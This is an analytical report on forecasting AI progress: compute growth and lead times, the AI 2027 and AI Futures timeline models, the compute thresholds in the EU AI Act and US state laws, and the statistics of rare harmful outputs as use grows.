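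Time horizons may not slow as soon as compute growth does. Epoch AI expects that a developer whose total compute growth slows could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another one or two years by taking compute from other uses. Suppose total research compute grows 2.2x a year and training starts with a tenth of it. Training's share would rise to 23% after one year and 52% after two, and a third year of 5x growth would be impossible. If algorithms responded immediately, the horizon would grow about 45% faster than the formula predicts in the first year and 25% faster in the second. A forecaster watching only training runs or time horizons could miss the start of a compute slowdown.

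Inference also uses chips that could otherwise go to R&D. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so R&D made up roughly 74% of the combined spending. If that share fell to 50% over four years while total compute grew 2.2x a year, R&D compute would grow 2.0x a year.

### Whether compute growth will slow

OpenAI's reported spending plans have risen since Whitfill and colleagues published their paper, so the compute projection behind their 2033 date is outdated. The effect on the forecast depends on when the extra spending happens. If OpenAI spent twice as much in every future year, horizons would eventually be 1.85 times as long as originally projected, but would then grow at the same slow rate. Postponing the slowdown has a larger effect. In the worked example, each month of postponement brings forward by a month any target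 that would still be reached after the slowdown begins.

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow because of lead times, the delay between planning an AI project and putting the resulting model to use. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors are likely to fund a smaller increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Larger projects take longer to build, so investors have to wait longer to see what each increase earns.

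| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

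Epoch AI's best guess is that lead times grow by about a year with every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

That delay depends on how the longer lead times add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would give a date of about 2032. Epoch AI gets 2035 by letting the delays accumulate. It is also unsure how much lead times grow per tenfold increase, and thinks it plausible that they grow by only four months.

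A trillion-dollar cluster in 2035 would mean that the dollar value of OpenAI's compute stock grew about 1.5x a year on average, down from 2.2x. Chips also get cheaper per FLOP. If a dollar buys 1.3x as many FLOP each year, growth in physical compute falls by about a third on a logarithmic scale. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon's doubling time would then lengthen from four months to about six, and growing from 12 to 167 hours would take 23 months instead of 15. The actual delay would probably be smaller over so short a period, since lead times lengthen gradually.

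Power is a plausible cause of delay. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI estimated a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts. But xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical. Developers can also build a large site in stages and apply for permits before they have all the money.

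Chip production is harder to speed up. The machines for an advanced factory take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installing them and reaching high output takes more time. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, produced one to two million H100s in 2024, while a $300 billion investment might require tens or hundreds of millions of chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which other companies make in their own factories, so a memory shortage could hold up deliveries even if TSMC expanded in time.

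Investors have been more willing to fund very large AI projects than many sceptics expected. Investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief in early 2024 when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, yet by May 2026 the industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year. Spending at that level leaves less room for further growth, because a few more doublings would take up a substantial share of the world economy.

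METR's assessment of Anthropic counts against a slowdown in the near term. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign that compute, data or algorithms would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months, though its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times and it wasn't confident in the conclusion. Epoch AI's argument is about later years, when developers will depend on power plants and chip factories that take several years to build.

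## AI 2027 and models in which AI speeds up its own drivers

Whitfill and colleagues assumed that AI labour does not speed up algorithmic progress. Forecasts that drop this assumption can give much earlier dates, because better AI then finds better algorithms, which make AI better still. The best known is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year.

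By December 2025 the group had postponed its median date for full coding automation by three to five years, mainly because its first model had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before that point.

### How AI 2027 projected its drivers

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a company would first have a superhuman coder. They defined this as an AI that codes 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and needs so little compute that the company could use 5% of its total to run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

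AI 2027's simpler forecasting method extended METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in March 2025 to the length a superhuman coder would need, which Lifland put at ten years of human work and Jurkovic at a month and a half. The preferred method estimated when AI would match the best humans on a set of research tasks, then added the months needed to close further gaps, such as working in large codebases or without feedback. Both methods then moved the forecast date earlier to account for AI speeding up research.

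The forecasters entered the path of compute growth as an input. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25x a year and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5x a year until December 2027, so that company's compute would grow 3.4x a year. After that, he expected limits on wafer production to slow growth in chip output from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x. The timelines model halved the rate of compute growth from 2029. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that even the halved rate, 2.35x a year, is implausible.

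Dean's compute projection has held up well so far. He put OpenAI's compute at the equivalent of 460,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024, and growth of 3.4x would have taken it to 1.6 million a year later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates 1.7 million. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* calculates that 12 gigawatts would mean its power capacity grows 2.5x a year. If compute per watt keeps growing about 1.3x a year, as OpenAI's did from 2023 to 2025, the company would end 2027 with almost 19 million H100-equivalents, within the 15 to 20 million Dean projected for the leading company.

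### A curve that reaches infinity

The shape of the growth curve was a weaker part of the forecast. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. They argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what this implies. If the first doubling takes time D and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

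D · (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α.

The total never exceeds D/α, however large n becomes. With D at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach each target, without accounting for AI speeding up research.

| Starting horizon | Target | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
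|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 work-months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 work-years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 work-years | 234 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, raising the target 80-fold delays arrival by only eight months, and so does lowering the starting point by a factor of 60 billion, to 15 nanoseconds. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation, which mixes several curve shapes, from that lower starting point, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026 and the median was 2035.

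titotal, a computational physicist, also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three free parameters. They matched the past almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other put it at a few months of work. With only 11 data points, METR's measurements could not settle which was right, so the forecasters' choice of curve largely determined the date. They had also fixed α at 10% in every simulation.

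This criticism applies less to the preferred method, in which the time horizon accounts for about 18 of the roughly 42 months Lifland estimated would follow the research-task benchmark. But the other 24 months came mostly from the forecasters' estimates of how long each gap would take to close, which nobody could yet check.

Lifland accepted some of the criticism and disputed the rest. In a May 2025 update, he let α vary, which moved the median of the simpler method by only a month. Modelling diminishing returns to research moved it by 13 months. The update as a whole moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. In December 2025, he and Jurkovic also disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated early research speed-ups and made the forecast date about nine months earlier.

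### The December 2025 model

The group's newer model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes, still takes compute and the number of human researchers from outside. It assigns fixed percentages of compute to training, experiments and AI coders. How much coding AI can do, how well it chooses experiments and how fast efficiency grows all come from inside the model. Leaving out constants, its central equations are

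E = C · S

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · T · X.

E is effective compute, C training compute and S algorithmic efficiency. T stands for research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and X for experiment throughput, the rate at which the company can carry them out. As before, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Throughput depends on experimental compute K and coding labour L, both adjusted for diminishing returns:

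X = (a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weight a sets how much compute matters relative to coding. The default ρ is about −0.16, which means that extra coders can partly make up for scarce compute but never replace it. The following run uses illustrative values:

1. A new model does so much coding that the company's coding labour rises tenfold. Work done in parallel has diminishing returns, so this counts as an increase of about 3.2x.
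2. The coders still have to wait for experiments to run. If even unlimited coding labour could speed up research only twentyfold, throughput rises 1.5x.
3. The new model also helps choose experiments and improves research taste by 1.2x. Total research effort, T · X, is now 1.8 times as high.
4. Efficiency, which had been tripling every year, grows 4.6x in the next year (with β set to 1).
5. Effective compute rises faster too. The next model can automate more coding and has better taste, and the cycle starts again.

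The fourth step of the original AI 2027 model rested on a mistaken implicit assumption that a permanent 1.8x increase in research effort would make efficiency grow 1.8 times as fast forever. Under that assumption, efficiency rises about 380x in three years. In the newer equations, the easier improvements run out and growth gradually returns to its old rate, so efficiency rises 48x in three years, compared with 27x without AI's help. It grows faster than that only if later models keep increasing research effort.

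### What happens when compute stops growing

Suppose AI has fully automated AI research, and the company then stops adding compute. More coders soon make little difference because they are all waiting for the same chips. Research can still speed up if AI's taste improves. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Efficiency then follows

dS/dt ∝ S^(1+m−β).

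If m is larger than β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates without any new compute. The group calls this a taste-only singularity. It describes the strength of the feedback by b, the time that one doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. In this simplified equation,

b = 2^(β/m − 1).

In AI 2027, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, a ratio called b. In the newer model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so b is 1.2. But b is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%.

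The next table shows how far efficiency rises after compute stops growing, if it had been tripling every year and β is 1.

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency keeps tripling | 3x | 9x | 27x |
| No feedback from AI | 2.1x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| Feedback with b = 1.2 | 2.7x | 6.1x | 12x |

With b at 0.7, efficiency would become infinite after about ten months, much like the time horizon on titotal's curve. In reality, efficiency would reach physical limits first, and the full model includes them.

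Efficiency growth fades slowly after compute stops growing. Its rate halves in about 11 months without feedback, but takes more than four years to halve with feedback at b = 1.2. In the second case, someone watching only algorithmic progress would see little change in the first year. If compute growth slows without stopping and b stays above 1, efficiency growth eventually falls roughly in proportion, as it did for Whitfill and colleagues without AI labour, but it takes much longer to do so.

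### Why the date moved

With every parameter at its median and an accelerating time horizon, the AI 2027 model forecast a superhuman coder for January 2027. The newer model forecasts one for December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes the five-year difference to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it reaches superhuman coding | 2 years |
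| The leading company's compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs experimental compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| Updated parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

About four of the five years therefore come from changes to the drivers and the feedback between them. Slower-than-expected progress in METR's 80% horizon accounts for only about seven months.

The forecast still depends heavily on the curve's shape. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that his version of the model puts the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, in 2029. The date moves to 2034 if the time horizon's doubling time stays constant instead of shrinking, or to 2030 if it stays constant at four months, which is close to the recent trend. titotal's criticism therefore also applies to the newer model, though the group now uses a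 range of shapes for the curve and lets users change it.

Both forecasters adjust the model's output to reach their final views. Lifland's version gives a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for modelling mistakes and shortages of training data. He gives it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. Kokotajlo added a year to his own median, making it 2030. In January 2026 the group corrected an error in its comparison with AI 2027, which moved the newer model's dates slightly later and slowed its forecast progress from superhuman coding to superintelligence.

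### How AI 2027 has fared

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared AI 2027 with events through the end of 2025 and found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the scenario's superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027. But in the scenario, AI speeds up research much more in 2026 and 2027 than in 2025, so the pace measured in 2025 is weak evidence about those two years, which matter most.

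The prediction of how much AI would speed up research was among the least accurate. The forecasters had set their starting value for early 2025 too high, before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed developers down. By late 2025, they thought the speed-up had roughly reached that starting value. OpenAI's compute grew at least as fast as Dean projected, so a shortage of compute is unlikely to explain the slower pace.

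Future time horizons may not show whether AI 2027 is on schedule. In the original model, progress at the scenario's speed leads to an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In the newer model, the same speed leads to a horizon of about a year, roughly 17 times as long.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Much of the evidence comes from people's estimates of their own productivity. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a survey in which researchers at Anthropic claimed gains of more than 100%, but also METR's finding that people systematically overestimate how much AI helps them. A reader commenting on the February review noted that users' self-reported speed-ups in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%.

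If each of these speed-ups counts as extra coding labour in the worked example, a gain of 30% raises experiment throughput by about 5%, and a gain of 700% raises it by about 44%. So even if engineers are working several times as fast, as reported, algorithmic progress may speed up much less. The calculation leaves out any improvement in research taste, which is harder to measure.

The 1.9-fold acceleration in capability growth that METR found at Anthropic is more direct evidence. But even if AI caused most of it, which is disputed, one year is too short to show whether the feedback will last. In the worked example, a single 3.5-fold jump in research effort makes efficiency grow 1.9 times as fast for a year, but less than 1.2 times as fast the year after. Several years of growth at 1.9 times the old rate, without faster growth in compute or staff, would be much stronger evidence that each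 generation of AI is adding to research effort.

### What the extra parameters buy

The AI Futures model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative with eight, whose median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035, and this doesn't require full coding automation or superhuman research taste. A forecaster who only needs a central date may gain little from the 25 extra parameters. But the simpler model assumes that compute keeps growing at current rates, so its date also depends on compute growth.

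*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lets even more of the drivers affect one another. It includes hardware and software research as well as investment in computing capacity, so compute is also an output of the model. Investors in the model pay extra to expand capacity quickly, which keeps compute from jumping as soon as AI becomes more profitable. With its median parameters, the model predicts that in 2034 AI will be able to do almost everything humans can.

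Models like these need many quantities that nobody has measured. The AI Futures group says that data support only some of its parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2x to 201x. A check on its assumptions about differences in human research taste used 12 survey responses. How fast AI's research taste improves strongly affects how soon superintelligence follows the automated coder, but the group had to estimate that rate from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other tasks.

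Some of these quantities could be measured better. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate from high-quality studies of how much AI speeds up coding, repeated every six months, than from time horizons, but no such series exists. Experiments could also compare AI's research taste with human researchers', which would help narrow the range for m.

Until then, a detailed model is most useful for questions that forecasters cannot answer by extending a trend line, such as what would happen if a company stopped buying chips. The answer depends heavily on whether m is larger or smaller than β, so a forecaster should run both cases. Averaging them would give a moderate slowdown, even though efficiency growth fades in one case and accelerates in the other.

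## Compute thresholds in law

The EU and several American states impose special duties on developers whose models took more than a certain number of FLOP to train. Each threshold relies on a forecast that this amount of training compute will continue to identify the models that need oversight. Forecasters can rerun a forecasting model when an input changes, as the AI Futures Project did eight months after publishing AI 2027, but a threshold written into a statute stays the same until someone amends the text.

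The forecast behind a compute threshold can be wrong in two opposite ways. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the kind of models that worried lawmakers can fall below the threshold. Developers also keep buying more compute, so models that are no longer exceptional end up above it. Lowering the threshold would reduce the first error but worsen the second.

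### The thresholds and who can change them

The EU's AI Act (July 2026 version, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, explains that the provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The Commission says it has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

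The Commission may also classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect advances such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but sets no date for a review.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also use 10^26, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency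 and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

| Law | Training compute | Further tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can add models below the line | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | The same revenue test, and over $100 million in compute costs | Takes effect in January 2027 |
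| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | The same revenue test | Enacted in 2026, with audits from 2028 |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10^26 operations | A lower line for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |

As enacted in 2025, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. New York's cost test adjusts part of the threshold automatically, because the amount of compute needed to meet it rises as compute gets cheaper. When a dollar buys 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million. Once a dollar buys more, a run has to be larger than 10^26 operations to count.

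### How models slip below the line

Suppose a capability took 10^25 FLOP when lawmakers set the threshold. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a developer who wants to reproduce it t years later needs

10^25 / g^t FLOP.

The table uses three of the growth rates from the research on algorithmic efficiency: Patel and Han's result from retraining small models, the usual central estimate for language models, and Scher's median for catch-up progress.

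| Efficiency growth per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | 6.4 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 |

Catch-up progress is the relevant kind here because the threshold is meant to cover the next developer to reach a capability that another already has. Scher's rate may overstate this progress. At 16x a year, a developer could match the EU threshold's reference capability after two years with 1/256 of the threshold compute. At 3x a year, it would need one-ninth, which is still a far larger gap than any plausible error in measuring a training run's compute.

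As training becomes more efficient, a given capability would fall below the higher American threshold sooner than below the EU's. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If efficiency improves 3x a year, another developer could match it with less than the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP after about 18 months, or after seven months at 16x a year. Matching it with less than the EU's threshold would become possible after about three and a half years at 3x, or 17 months at 16x.

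*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposed regulating compute, warned that hardware and software progress would weaken many such measures by making a given level of capability cheaper. Better software reduces the number of FLOP a capability takes, while cheaper hardware doesn't change that number but lets more developers afford runs above a FLOP threshold.

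### How ordinary models rise above it

Training GPT-4 took about twice the compute of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, and training Grok 4 took about fifty times as much as the threshold. As the largest training runs grew, many other developers also passed the threshold. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above it and could not rule out another 22. It considered its estimate precise for only nine of the 33. Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 appeared to be above 10^26 FLOP.

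To estimate how fast such counts will grow, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) simulates future releases in three steps:

1. It projects the compute of each year's largest training run from spending on hardware, the computing speed a dollar buys and the length of the run.
2. It spreads other models out below that maximum, using the distribution of compute between 2010 and 2024 and adjusting it for the number of models expected near the frontier.
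3. It projects how many notable models developers will publish, draws that many from the distribution and counts those above the threshold.

Epoch AI counts a model as notable if, for example, it is widely cited, widely used, expensive to train or the best of its kind. Epoch AI's median scenario continues past trends, with training compute for the largest run growing 4.6x a year. In the conservative scenario, investment stops growing once developers have finished the clusters they were already building. The aggressive scenario assumes an investment boom with many more competitors. Epoch AI lowered its investment figures for the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that they implied an unreasonable demand for power in 2030.

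| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models published in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | about 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the number of models above 10^26 roughly doubles every year from 2027 to 2030. These are running totals, so they include models that developers may have withdrawn by then. But Epoch AI includes only public models and counts all versions built on one base model as a single entry, so a regulator who examined each version separately would have more to review than the table shows.

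Fewer models seem to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP than forecast. Crowell & Moring wrote in 2026 that only a handful had, whereas the median forecast was about 10 by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. That is closer to the conservative scenario, although the firm gave no list and secrecy about training compute makes any public count too low. Developers may also be departing from the historical distribution that Epoch AI assumed. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and if other developers do the same, fewer models will exceed the threshold even as their capabilities improve.

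The EU is likely to face the pressure first because its threshold is lower. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of additional models were about to pass it in the spring of 2026. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That was just over one person for each model Epoch AI had found a year earlier.

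Lowering the threshold to keep up with algorithmic progress would multiply the workload. If efficiency has grown 3x a year since 2023, a threshold equivalent to the original 10^25 FLOP would be about 4 × 10^23 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 by May 2025, about ten times as many as it had found above 10^25.

### Why training compute is losing its link to risk

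Even a perfectly updated threshold would measure only the compute used in training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways to improve a model's results after training. A user can have it reason step by step, let it look up documents, or generate many answers and keep the best one. These methods all use extra inference compute, which a training threshold does not count.

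*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a developer could use more inference compute to make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. The gains tend to level off, though, and getting past each plateau takes substantial research, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the inference compute might waste most of it. But the paper also includes results from the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning competition, in which compute could grow 10,000-fold without the gains levelling off.

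If the threshold also counted inference compute, the same model could be above it for one customer and below it for another, and the provider would not know at release which customers would put it above. The paper suggests keeping the training threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adding a lower one for some systems, but lawmakers would still have to decide which systems those are.

Distilling a large model into a small one can also keep a model below a compute threshold. If the small model takes 3% of the compute to train, as DistilBERT did, a developer could distil a 10^26 FLOP model into one that takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. Whether the small model stays below it legally depends on how regulators count compute. The AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, a term that Erben and colleagues say needs clarification. They recommend counting all computation that directly contributes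 to updating a deployed model's parameters, with specific exceptions. Counting the large model's training compute as well would close the loophole but might also cover many small models that pose little risk.

Models with published parameters are even harder to cover with a compute threshold. The original developer may have to comply with the law, but someone who downloads the model has done no training. Fine-tuning the model (training it a little further for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so someone could alter a 10^26 FLOP model with under 10^24 FLOP of their own.

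Epoch AI's 2025 review found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on several benchmarks. If dangerous capabilities spread at the same pace, regulators have about a year between their first appearance in a large developer's model and their arrival on consumer hardware. The real lag could be longer, because the benchmarks did not test dangerous capabilities and open developers may tune their models to score well on them. A stricter compute threshold would lengthen the lag only if it affected what developers choose to publish.

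### Compute as a first filter

In a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker calls current hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain and changes so quickly.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Heim also helped write the later EU study of the same name. They present compute as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. Capability tests and other checks come afterwards, so compute does not have to measure risk. They therefore consider it misguided to argue over whether compute or capability thresholds are better.

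The EU study gives practical reasons for starting with compute. Developers can estimate it before training begins, but they can test capabilities only once a model exists. Outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Because large runs are expensive, the duties fall mainly on well-funded companies. Erben and colleagues accept that pre-training compute now correlates less strongly with capability, but found that other measures did worse on these points.

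This defence works well for ordinary models above the line, because their developers only have to do some extra testing before regulators can move on. But the law may never require anyone to run the tests that would reveal a dangerous model below the line. The EU can designate such a model if somebody notices it. Under Illinois's definition, a model that took fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

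Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds overlaps with Heim and Koessler's defence of them. She objects to thresholds that stay fixed, and they want more research on the trends that should guide updates. Heim and Koessler also regard effective compute as a promising replacement for raw FLOP, but estimates of efficiency growth vary so widely that a legal definition of effective compute would be easy to dispute.

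### Keeping the threshold current

The simplest remedy is to revise the number on a schedule. If lawmakers want the threshold to drift by no more than a factor of k from its intended value, and the relevant quantity changes by a factor of g each year, they have to revise it every

ln k / ln g years.

To stay accurate within a factor of 3, a compute threshold needs revision once a year if efficiency grows 3x a year, and about every five months if it grows 16x a year. If the threshold is meant to follow the largest training runs, whose compute has grown about 5x a year, it needs revision about every eight months.

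The EU has moved much more slowly. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July 2025 France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but Bertuzzi found in April 2026 that it had not committed to doing so. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a November discussion of the panel's first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, but does not mention the threshold.

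Frequent revision also makes the law less predictable. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers should notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training, before the run starts. A threshold that changed every few months could impose new duties on a developer halfway through building a model, or remove duties it had already paid to meet.

Before choosing a schedule for changing a compute threshold, regulators have to decide whether it should rise or fall. Erben and colleagues define high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under that definition, the EU's threshold should rise as the frontier advances, since a model at GPT-4's level is no longer among the most advanced. If the aim is instead to cover any model that could cause a particular harm, such as helping someone build a weapon, the threshold should fall as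 algorithms improve.

Erben and colleagues recommend the first aim, using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A relative threshold could do this automatically, for example by covering every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Measured against Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, between the EU and US figures. In Epoch AI's median scenario, a relative threshold like this would cover 11 notable models published in 2030, a manageable number. It would cover 3 in the conservative scenario and 56 in the aggressive one.

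A relative threshold, however, stops covering older capabilities. Suppose the largest run grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x. Two years after a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run, another developer could match its capabilities with about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the threshold would have risen to 1.25 × 10^27, more than twenty times the size of the new run. Developers would also need to know the size of their competitors' largest runs, which is often secret.

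Capability tests assess danger more directly than compute thresholds do, and the AI Act already allows the Commission to classify a model using benchmarks and other technical tools. But a model's score depends on how much inference compute the testers use and how well they prompt it. Fixed pass marks also go out of date, as METR's tasks did within months of their expansion. Tests work best as the second stage that Heim and Koessler describe, after a measure that takes less work has been used to choose which models to test.

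Regulators could also count users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. Some harms, such as those from a biased model, become systemic only when enough people rely on the model. This criterion would catch a popular model that took little compute to train, but it would miss a dangerous model with few users, and regulators could apply it only after release.

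Illinois's SB 315 defines a large frontier developer by both compute and revenue. The company must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such companies must publish a yearly plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. From January 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they meet the law's requirements for these plans, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

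The revenue test spares small companies the cost of an audit, and the audit covers the whole company's procedures, so the work does not grow in proportion to the number of models. But a developer must meet the compute threshold first, so the revenue test does not capture models trained with less than 10^26 operations. It may also miss new companies that have raised a lot of money but sell very little. A start-up with $50 million in annual revenue, tripling each year, would take more than two years to reach $500 million and could train several frontier models before it had to be audited.

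## Rare harmful behaviour when use grows

A threshold on training compute applies equally to a model that answers a thousand requests a day and one that answers a billion. But a harmful behaviour too rare to appear in a developer's tests can occur daily as use grows. This risk comes from models already in use and is separate from the risk a developer creates by advancing the frontier of AI capabilities.

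### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose every request has the same small probability p of producing a harmful output, and the requests are independent. The chance of at least one harmful output in N requests is then

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN).

pN is the expected number of harmful outputs. When it is well below 1, it is also roughly the chance of at least one harmful output. The table shows the results if p is one in a million.

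| Requests | Expected harmful outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically certain |

A developer who tests 1,000 requests has a one in a thousand chance of seeing this failure. If none of N test requests fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N at 95% confidence, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A thousand tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion requests. To show that the rate is below one in a billion this way, the developer would have to run about three billion tests without a failure.

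### Forecasting the worst requests from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate such risks from far fewer tests. A model that refuses a request 999 times may comply on the thousandth, so a single answer shows only whether the model failed that time. A developer can also measure the probability that the model will comply, which Jones and colleagues call the request's elicitation probability.

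Requests differ widely in how likely they are to cause a failure. If request i has elicitation probability pᵢ and the model answers each request once, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

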